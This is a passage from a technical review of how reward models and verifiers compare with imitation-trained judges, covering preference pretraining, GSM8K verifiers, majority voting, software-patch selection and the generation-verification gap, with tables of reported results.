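They tested this idea with 676 artificial symbols, one for every ordered pair of capital letters. They put the symbols in a random order and used it to build a fine-tuning dataset in which each text was one symbol repeated several times. For pretraining, they made four scrambled versions of the order by swapping symbols at random. A fifth dataset was based on the original order but recorded only whether each symbol was in the top half, which they labelled good, or the bottom half.

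The number of swaps determines roughly how many pairs of symbols each version puts in the right order:

| Pretraining data | Random swaps | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly scrambled | 10 | 98% | 2% |
| Moderately scrambled | 40 | 93% | 7% |
| Strongly scrambled | 160 | 77% | 23% |
| Very strongly scrambled | 640 | 55% | 45% |
| Good-or-bad labels | None | 50% | 0% |

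The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the model did worse than one with no such pretraining. Binary pretraining worked about as well as the moderately scrambled order, even though binary labels order only half the pairs. Leaving pairs unordered therefore seems to do much less harm than ordering them wrongly. A ranking that closely matches the final task is still better than binary labels, but developers rarely have one.

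The test somewhat favored binary labels, because they came from the original order and contained no mistakes. Labels from Stack Exchange would sometimes differ from what people want in a summary, just as a ranking would. A fairer test would have split each scrambled order into a good half and a bad half.

### Adding imitation to discrimination

Preference model pretraining worked well only when it included imitation. Askell and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the pairwise loss and the imitation loss for the better text in each pair:

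$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda L_{\text{pair}} + \mu L_{\text{copy}}$$

Here the imitation loss covered the entire text, including the prompt. They compared four kinds of preparation, then fine-tuned every model with both losses:

| Preparation | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Effect on later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Baseline |
| Imitation only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
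| Discrimination only | 1 | 0 | Better with very little data, then worse than the baseline |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently better than the baseline |

They illustrated this by pretraining on Reddit and then fine-tuning on summaries and HellaSwag, and saw similar results on their other datasets. Imitation alone made little difference, which is unsurprising because it only extends ordinary pretraining. The benefit of the combined loss must therefore come from using both parts together.

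The researchers hypothesize that discrimination alone rewards shortcuts. A model might learn that popular comments have a certain length or use certain words, which would help it predict votes but not judge summaries. To predict every token of a good text, it has to track much more of the language. The hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't check which features each model had learned.

Imitation was a rival way to score responses in the main comparison, but in this experiment it helped a discriminator transfer what it had learned to new data. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the combined pretraining significantly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones.

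### More data, larger judges

Recent work on scaling suggests why differences between label types might fade in large datasets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and served as the measure of true quality. The improvement over the original generator grew roughly in proportion to

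$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on how far selection or training can move the generator's distribution, measured by KL divergence. The formula fitted the results closely with both clean and noisy labels.

This growth is very slow. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the improvement by only about 40%, and discarding half of 100,000 comparisons lowers it by about 3%. Aouad and colleagues studied only comparisons, but if good-or-bad labels follow a similar law, using a less efficient label would reduce the improvement only slightly once there is plenty of data. That would be consistent with the narrowing gap in the Meta experiment.

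Some judges stop improving with much less data. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge that assesses responses against written criteria improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed about the same up to 20,000. The criteria probably supply much of what a reward model would otherwise have to learn from examples.

Larger judges can help too, but accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably predict how useful they are for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. All learned from the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter judge that had been trained on Reddit votes. Some learned by imitation to state the verdict directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct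 verdict.

The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But the direct judges trained better story-writing models in seven of eight matched settings, according to the 32-billion-parameter judge. For some reasoning judges, an earlier, less accurate checkpoint trained better writers than a later one. The reasoning and direct judges also differed in training method, so the cause of the direct judges' advantage is unclear. Increasing a direct judge's size produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

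Most comparisons of binary and ranked labels measure accuracy on fixed pairs. Given what Raychev and colleagues found, a lead of two or three points on such a test is weak evidence that one kind of label would train a better generator.

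## Verifiers for mathematics and code: classifiers that beat copying

In October 2021, shortly before the Anthropic paper appeared, OpenAI researchers published a result that seems to contradict it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers on solutions to school math problems labeled right or wrong. When a verifier picked the best of 100 solutions from a 6-billion-parameter model, the system solved slightly more problems than a model about 30 times larger, with 175 billion parameters, trained only by imitation.

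### Building a verifier from 7,500 problems

Their dataset, GSM8K, has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and comes with a solution written by a person in ordinary sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on these solutions for two passes through the data. This generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers labelled each of the 750,000 solutions correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. A second model, starting from the generator's weights, learned to predict the labels.

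They stopped training the generator early to keep its samples varied. With more passes over the training data, its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples peaked within a few passes and then fell.

The verifier predicts the probability that a solution is correct after every token. It was trained to minimise the squared difference between prediction and label, instead of the logistic loss. Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, and the choice between them made a negligible difference. A verifier that predicted only at the end of the solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted and ended up performing worse. The researchers suspect that predicting throughout makes a model judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

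The verifier also kept training on the imitation loss. Its training data were half labelled samples and half human solutions, so each human solution appeared 100 times. This combination worked better than training on the labels alone, and Askell and colleagues later found much the same when they pretrained reward models. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a model that better understands the language of solutions can better tell them apart.

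### Where the verifier helped and where it didn't

On small training sets, the verifier did not help. All correct solutions to a problem end in the same number, so a verifier can lower its loss by memorising that number, which is useless on a new problem. With few problems, the verifier memorises the answers before it learns anything general about correct reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifier started to help with fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter one.

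For the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of samples per problem up to about 400, then declined as the verifier gave high scores to more wrong solutions. Some of the Anthropic code curves have a similar shape. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer reduced the decline. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

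A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues thought this hinted that the verifier often relied on rather coarse signs of quality instead of checking each step.

They also estimated that a model trained by copying alone would need about $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reports that a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solves 82% of the test problems with a single sample after reinforcement learning on the training problems.

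### Why both 2021 results can hold

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI compared the answer their verifier ranked highest among 100 samples with a single answer generated at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Their gain therefore combines the effects of extra sampling and the verifier. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used both the imitation model and the reward model to rank the same 100 samples, so extra sampling helped both equally.

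The imitation models also had different training data. On GSM8K, the imitation model trained on 7,500 human solutions, while the verifier also trained on 750,000 labelled solutions from the generator. On the Anthropic code task, the imitation model trained on the passing programs from the same collection that the reward model learned from. Cobbe and colleagues did not try the equivalent for GSM8K, which would have been to fine-tune on the generator's own correct solutions, about 150,000 at a pass rate of 20%. Some of the verifier's lead may therefore have come from having more text to learn from, and not from the bad solutions in particular.

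Ranking by log-probability would probably not have closed the gap on GSM8K by much. An answer at temperature 0 is already a rough attempt at the most probable response, so picking the most probable of 100 samples adds little. More recent results point the same way. Korman tested several ways to choose among 32 sampled solutions per problem on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target. The comparison counted only problems where some samples were right and others wrong.

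| How the solution is chosen | GSM8K, % correct | Countdown, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Highest log-probability under the generator | 63.1 | 75.7 |
| Shortest reasoning | 69.9 | 86.9 |
| Most common answer | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| Verifier | 76.5 | 96.9 |

On GSM8K, choosing solutions by log-probability was no better than choosing at random, and the verifier beat it by 13 points. On Countdown, log-probability helped, but less than taking the shortest solution. For code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found a modest gain from log-probability with a 12-billion-parameter model. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022) used a much weaker generator, with 125 million parameters, and found that ranking programs by their probability did slightly worse than not ranking them. A separately trained ranker did best. These results make the Anthropic tie on code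 look more unusual than it did in 2021.

Korman's verifier also helps to show what an imitation-trained judge lacks, because its score is itself a log-probability. It is a language model $q$ that reads the problem $x$ and the final answer $a$, and then rates how probable the generator's reasoning $c$ is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|c|+1}\log q(c \mid x, a)$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning. Korman first trained $q$ to imitate reasoning that had led to correct answers. The resulting model tended to ignore the answer it was given, and some of the reasoning it produced led to wrong answers. Korman then added a penalty that uses the failures:

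$$\max\bigl(1 - (\ell_+ - \ell_-),\; 0\bigr)$$

$\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities that $q$ gives to reasoning that led to correct and incorrect answers. The penalty disappears once $\ell_+$ exceeds $\ell_-$ by 1 nat per token. A score built from token probabilities can therefore work well for judging responses, at least when the model has also trained on wrong ones. Korman's comparison would be stronger evidence if it included a selection result for the version trained by imitation alone.

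### Two meanings of "more data"

Askell and colleagues attributed the difference from the OpenAI result to their code models' earlier training on 100 billion tokens of Python. The GSM8K solutions total perhaps two million tokens, at a few hundred each. On this account, an imitation model trained on enough relevant text can already evaluate solutions well, so a classifier adds little.

Yet within GSM8K, more data favoured the verifier. The two findings are compatible if labelled problems and relevant text have different effects. More labelled problems make it harder for a verifier to rely on memorised answers, so its lead over imitation grows. That lead shrinks when there is more relevant text, because the text improves the probabilities that an imitation model uses for ranking.

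But with about 500,000 functions and eight programs for each, the Anthropic team could have trained a model on up to four million labelled programs, compared with OpenAI's 750,000 labelled solutions. If the amount of labelled data were all that mattered, the classifier's lead should have been larger on code than on mathematics. The Anthropic explanation is right only if the Python pretraining outweighed this advantage.

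Korman's GSM8K result makes that explanation harder to believe. The generator had been trained on the GSM8K training problems until it stopped improving, yet its log-probabilities still couldn't be used to identify correct solutions. But reinforcement learning may affect probabilities differently from imitation, and long chains of reasoning leave more room for irrelevant differences in wording than short functions do. Neither 2021 team varied the amount of relevant pretraining while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation remains a guess.

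### A later test on LeetCode problems

An informal study, published as online notes, tested the Anthropic claim on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. It used 1,890 problems from before July 2023 for training and 200 from contests in the following year for testing. The solutions came from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The study reports that models trained by imitation could learn to tell good solutions from bad when each problem came with one good-bad pair, but not when it came with several. It attributes the failure to task difficulty, since LeetCode problems are harder than the functions in the Anthropic dataset. Harder problems may well produce wrong programs that look nearly right, and a model trained without such programs gets no training signal to score them low.

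Another possible reason is the number of comparisons. If a problem has four correct and four incorrect solutions, an imitation model has four examples to copy, while a pairwise loss can use 16 pairs. Those pairs carry no more information than the eight labels, however. With one pair per problem, both methods have just one training item per problem.

The study also used far fewer problems than the Anthropic team did, which by that team's reasoning should have weakened imitation, so it can't show that difficulty was the cause. The finding is worth following up, but it is also tentative because an accuracy near 50% on 200 test problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

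### Verifiers against a majority vote

Since 2021, majority voting, also called self-consistency, has become a standard baseline, and it is stronger than a single answer. The system samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, which requires no labels or second model. If a verifier can't beat majority voting, its training on bad solutions has added nothing that more sampling wouldn't have provided.

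Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They collected ten solutions to each training problem from ten different models and discarded problems where all ten were right or all ten wrong. For each of the remaining 11,420 problems, they trained the verifier with the pairwise loss on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. The table shows accuracy with 32 samples on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

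| How the answer is chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Verifier's top choice | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by verifier score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The verifier's top choice clearly beat a single sample, which is roughly the comparison Cobbe and colleagues made, but it lost to the vote on all three mathematics sets. The verifier was useful only when combined with the vote, where it added 0.5 to 2.5 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points there is less than one problem. The lead appeared on all four benchmarks, though, which makes it more believable.

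A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three solutions reach the answer 12, each with a score of 0.4, and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.9. Picking the top-scoring solution returns 15, but the weighted vote returns 12, by 1.2 to 0.9. A single overrated solution can mislead top-score selection much more easily than a weighted vote, and this effect grows with the number of solutions. With 128 samples, *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that picking the top-scoring solution was on average more than 10 points less accurate than a weighted vote.

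An old verifier may not help a newer generator. *TrajSelector* (2025) drew 32 samples per problem from Qwen3-8B. Choosing among them at random gave 46.4% accuracy, and choosing with Math-Shepherd, a verifier from the previous generation of models, gave 46.7%. A majority vote gave 54.2%. Verifiers learn from the mistakes of particular generators, and newer models probably make different ones.

In Korman's results, the verifier beat the vote when correct solutions were in the minority. On GSM8K problems of this kind, the verifier was correct 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. Where most samples were right, the verifier was correct 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving the verifier about one point ahead overall, which is within the noise for 472 problems. On Countdown, the verifier found the correct minority 92.9% of the time. But a Countdown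 answer is a complete arithmetic expression that any program can check by evaluating it, so the task doesn't need a learned verifier.

On harder problems, verifiers still miss much of the possible gain from selecting among samples. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 31,701 labelled solutions and tested it on 441 geometry problems, most of which an existing solver had failed to solve. A single sample was right 24.2% of the time, and a pool of 16 samples contained the right answer for 68.9% of problems. A vote weighted by the verifier reached 38.0%, closing less than a third of that gap. The vote did particularly badly when only one or two of the 16 samples were right.

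Yue and Qu also checked whether solutions labeled "correct" on this task were soundly reasoned. They took 195 solutions with the right final number and asked another language model, which did not know the answer, whether the premises supported the reasoning. It accepted 12 and rejected 181. People who reviewed 20 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. Cobbe and colleagues had warned that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and nearly all the solutions in this sample did. A verifier trained on such labels learns to recognize solutions that end in the right number, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

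### Choosing between software patches

A majority vote only works if answers can be matched. Two correct patches for the same bug rarely contain the same code, so there are usually no matching answers to count, and developers of coding systems have more reason to train a verifier.

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used verifiers with agents that repair real software projects. These agents are language models that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. The team first trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 18,000 recorded attempts by a larger model. They then trained verifiers on 5,000 attempts that had fixed the problem and 13,000 that had not. At test time, the agent made 16 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported bugs and requests, and the verifier picked one.

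| Agent | Verifier | Training attempts for the verifier | Issues resolved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None, single attempt | – | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion, yes-or-no word | 6,000 | 47.6 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion, yes-or-no word | 18,000 | 49.6 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion, scalar output | 18,000 | 46.8 |
| 32 billion | None, single attempt | – | 52.6 |
| 32 billion | 8 billion, yes-or-no word | 18,000 | 56.6 |
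| 32 billion | 30 billion, yes-or-no word | 18,000 | 58.8 |

Tripling the training data added 2 points, or ten issues out of 500, and the gap widened as the pool grew. A larger verifier added 2.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter agent but made almost no difference for the smaller one. Tao and colleagues suggest that a stronger agent makes subtler mistakes, which take a more capable verifier to spot. Cobbe and colleagues' small verifiers may have done well partly because the errors of 2021 models were easy to notice.

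The team calls the yes-or-no verifier "generative", but it writes no reasoning. It reads the attempt and predicts "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. As on the ETHICS tasks, imitating one of two words amounts to classification. Both verifiers are therefore binary classifiers, but one takes its score from the model's existing word probabilities and the other from a new output layer. The existing probabilities worked better here, by 2.8 points. This doesn't contradict the earlier results in favour of scalar outputs, which were compared with the probability of the response itself, not the probability of a verdict on it. The GSM8K verifier had also reused the existing output layer, by rescaling the logit of one spare token.

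Using the verifier to choose among 16 attempts per issue added 6.2 points to the larger agent's score. Imitation had already raised the same model from 23.2% to 52.6%. The comparison favors imitation, since the recorded attempts came from a much larger model and contained its knowledge. The team also did not rank the 16 attempts by log-probability, so it is unclear how much of the 6.2-point gain an imitation-trained judge could have achieved.

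### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Many recent verifiers write an analysis of a solution before giving a verdict. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) trains a judge of this kind for code. The judge reads several programs for one problem, may reason about them, and then ranks them. Its reward is the share of pairs of one working and one failing program in which it ranks the working program higher. The labels are strictly binary because a program that fails on a rare input is wrong even if it passes most tests.

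Verifiers that write out their reasoning use a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues measured how much on AIME 2025, where generating 32 solutions took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small verifier added 2%. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning, took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations, enough to generate about 50 more solutions. With a time limit of 13.8 minutes per problem, the small verifier combined with voting was 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall. At 15.7 minutes the difference was 2.8 points, and beyond about 22.5 minutes Heimdall was more accurate, because by then extra samples added little.

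A verifier that reasons may also succeed without judging the candidates, by solving the problem itself and picking whichever candidate agrees with its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined this in questions about videos, with five verifiers choosing from the same candidates. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, and weak verifiers often chose by an answer's position in the list instead of by what the video showed. Whether a verifier beat the majority vote depended first on how much room the vote left for improvement, and then on the verifier's strength. Selection did produce real gains on the TempCompass benchmark, where a verifier built on a different model from the generator beat the vote by 7.94 points.

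## Why judging can be easier to learn than generating

Training a generator with a reward model usually produces a better generator than training it directly on the same data. This is surprising because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, a reward model contains no information beyond its training data and the language model it started from. Sampling from the generator adds no human judgments either, because the reward model scores the samples. Direct training should therefore do at least as well, since it skips a step that can only lose information.

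Their explanation is that on many tasks, a rule for judging responses is simpler to learn than a rule for producing good ones, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. They studied preference data, in which every comparison contains a better and a worse response. They say the same argument could cover demonstrations and reward models trained on right-or-wrong labels, but they did not work out these cases beyond the self-play result on demonstrations described earlier. Their experiments test whether it is better to train a judge or a generator first, using the same comparisons for both. They don't compare learning from good responses alone with learning from good and bad ones.

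### When the reward model makes no difference

The direct method puts the generator's own log-probabilities into the pairwise loss as scores. The two-stage method first fits a reward model $r$ with the same loss. Reinforcement learning then looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the generator spreads its probability. If nothing restricts the generator, the best one gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$.

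Theorem 2.2 in the paper assumes that reward models and generators can express exactly the same functions, so that every reward model's scores are the log-probabilities of some generator, and the other way round. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Both methods start by minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function. The reward model's scores are therefore $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the generator that direct training finds.
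2. Reinforcement learning now aims for probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. But $e^{\log \hat\pi}$ is just $\hat\pi$, and its probabilities already add up to one.
3. Since $\hat\pi$ is one of the available generators, reinforcement learning returns it.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. The best reward scores differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39, so reinforcement learning makes A four times as probable as B, an 80% to 20% split. Direct training produces the same split because the best log-probabilities also differ by 1.39.

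The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible responses, as long as both stages find the exact optimum. A second version, in which training also keeps the generator close to a reference model, further requires that the generator can represent the ideal solution.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the two-stage method with DPO, the standard direct method, assuming unlimited data and a reward model and generator that can't express the same functions. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the generator can't represent the ideal policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. They saw both patterns with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Reinforcement learning did better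 when they froze half of the generator's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last block and the scalar layer of the reward model. The first test favored reinforcement learning because it used the true reward instead of a learned one.

### The gap on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tried to match the theorem's conditions in practice. They used Pythia language models and about 93,000 of the human comparisons from Learn to Summarize. Reward models and generators started from the same imitation-trained model and learned from the same comparisons. The team used the DPO loss for both methods to avoid comparing two algorithms. For the two-stage method, which they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting model, had the reward model rank them, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new training pair. They drew these samples only once, at the start,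 so the training data did not reflect later changes in the generator.

The table shows the share of 600 posts for which OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, as reported by Swamy and colleagues.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
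| Online DPO from the imitation model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The two-stage method was about 6 points better at both sizes, with the same starting point and number of training steps. It also added 9.6 and 4.5 points to models that had already been through DPO, without new human judgments.

In an experiment reported only in the preprint, Swamy and colleagues varied how much of the comparison data they used and found a roughly steady difference of 10 to 12 points. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size. If the generation-verification gap is the cause, the difference should vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the best generator. A steady difference doesn't contradict this, but it means the prediction hasn't been tested on a large enough dataset.

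### Why a judge might need fewer examples

A Sudoku puzzle illustrates the idea. To check a completed grid, one looks for repeated digits in each row, column and box. To fill in the first square correctly, one has to know whether the rest of the grid can still be completed. A language model is in a similar position, because it chooses the first token before it has written the others. In the reinforcement learning problem above, its ideal logit for a token is, up to a constant,

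$$\log \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum runs over every response that begins with the text so far and that token. The reward model has to learn $r$, while the generator has to learn these sums, which can be far more complicated even when $r$ is simple. It doesn't help that each can be calculated from the other, because calculating the sums from $r$ is the hard part.

This alone doesn't explain why the reward model needs less data. The theorem assumes there are as many possible reward models as generators, and in standard learning theory the number of candidates determines how many examples are needed. Swamy and colleagues add a second assumption, that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Under this assumption, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second returns a generator that is optimal for it. The two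 stages therefore search only the generators that are optimal for some simple reward model, while direct training searches all generators. Restricting direct training to the same generators would give the same result, but it is unclear how to do that without training a reward model first.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a small artificial task with two-token responses. They assume that the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to $(k \log d)/n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about three times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error.

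The result depends on how one fits the reward model. The proof uses a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features to choose from. The error bound for a faster method isn't tight enough to prove any advantage over DPO. People don't train neural reward models with either method. But in the paper's experiments, which used ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed the scores implied by DPO when data were scarce.

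### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why the two-stage method might perform better. The most obvious is that a generator learns more from its own samples than from other samples. They reply that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, so the samples add no information. In principle, one could compute the best generator for a reward model without sampling.

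But redundant data can still make a solution easier to find. To test this, the team added posts from the imitation dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs for online training. Win rates barely changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. More samples of this kind evidently don't help much, but the test doesn't show whether the first batch had already made training easier.

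Another possibility is that DPO fails to keep the generator close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this probably contributes. But they cite experiments in which an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference did not completely close the gap, and they note that their own two methods used the same penalty. The shared penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty in DPO acts only through the responses in the data, and a fixed dataset can miss responses that the generator is likely to write. The same formula may therefore restrain the generator better when the data are its own samples.

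Online DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may come partly from reward models being better at using varied data. The human comparisons involved summaries from many sources, so the team built a narrower dataset from the imitation model's samples alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. DPO then reached a 56.8% win rate and online DPO from the same starting point reached 58.8%, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2. The team expected it to shrink because the reward model was now relabelling samples from the same generator. But applying online DPO after ordinary DPO still raised the win rate to 65.2%, which is hard to explain by varied data alone.

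Reward models may also generalize better to new kinds of response, but this last candidate explanation does not account for their advantage over judges based on log-probability on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. At 1.4 billion parameters, the likelihood of those held-out preferences was 0.593 for the reward model, 0.567 for a judge that used plain log-probabilities, and 0.526 for one trained with DPO.

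### Tasks on which the gap should disappear

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough to judge them. Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among summaries written by generators with 1.4 and 6.9 billion. The size of the reward model made almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, although noisy human labels could also keep larger judges from doing better. In work by Stiennon and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues, however, larger judges helped somewhat.

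The team then looked for tasks where writing should be no harder than judging. One was to summarize a post in two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the winners. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons against reference summaries, and adding online DPO raised the win rate by 1.3 points, to 23.2%. The same step had added 8.4 points on full-length summaries labelled by GPT-4o. The two experiments also differed in the source of their pairs, because the imitation model had written the full-length ones.

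The other task kept the summaries long but made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To predict it perfectly, a reward model would have to contain the text of every reference, and a generator with the same information could copy it out. Online DPO did not improve the score, which was 0.354 after ordinary DPO and 0.352 after the extra online stage. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

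The two-word task is a better test than the ROUGE-L task because GPT-4o's choices should be reasonably easy to learn. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't see the reference will rank summaries poorly, and a poor judge is of little use for training under any of the explanations above.

### Judging without being able to generate

An imitation-trained judge scores a response by its log-probability. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that difficulty in generating correct responses need not make a model a worse judge. They study the score used in DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the scale. SPIN uses a score of the same form. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the model never has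 to increase the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose a model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts. With $\delta = \beta$, it could become a perfect judge and still succeed fewer than three times in a billion.

They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with this score picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a reward model with a scalar output. But it couldn't generate any valid routes, even for the networks in its training set.

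Razin and colleagues blame the form of the score instead. Making one wording more probable takes probability away from other wordings, including those that mean the same thing. In one experiment, they trained two kinds of judge, a scalar reward model and one based on log-probabilities, to prefer a few phrases of agreement to a few phrases of disagreement. Both were perfect on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the scalar reward model was still perfect, but the judge based on log-probabilities was right only about 2% of the time, which means it almost always preferred disagreement.

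The same weakness appeared with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained on ordinary chat preferences or on mathematics:

| Training data | Test responses | Scalar output, % correct | Log-probability score, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
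| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Similar problems, different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The scalar output was not generally better on unfamiliar subjects, and judges trained on chat did better on mathematics and code with the log-probability score than with the scalar output.

This weakens one part of the argument from the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues used the gap to explain why reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons, but sensitivity to wording is now a better-supported explanation. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still explain why reinforcement learning produces better generators than DPO.

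Their proof doesn't quite cover the imitation-trained judge of 2021, which used no reference model and never trained on bad responses. That judge may do worse because its score is a plain log-probability, which keeps any advantage the starting model gives a wrong answer. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes that advantage.

### A simple rule can be learned from good responses alone

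A learner can benefit from a simple judging rule even without examples of bad responses. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions with many correct answers, where the learner sees only one for each question. They assume that the rule for correctness comes from a limited set of candidate rules, but make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

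That choice can be very complicated. If a question has ten correct answers, there are 1,023 different subsets from which a demonstrator could pick evenly, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each further question. Ordinary imitation tries to reproduce the demonstrator's choices, even though a user needs only one correct answer. Joshi and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation can fail in this setting, however simple the rule for correctness is.

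They also give a method that succeeds. When the demonstrations are always correct, the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, divided by the acceptable error. With 1,000 candidate rules and an error of 5%, it needs roughly 140 demonstrations, ignoring constants. This number doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has.

Labelled failures are therefore one way, but not the only way, to make a model learn a rule instead of a style. The result is theoretical, and its guarantee would be of little practical use for a large neural network, which can represent too many rules. Still, it suggests that some of imitation's disadvantage comes from the loss it minimizes, and would remain even if the good responses contained all the information needed.

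### Predictions for the 2021 datasets

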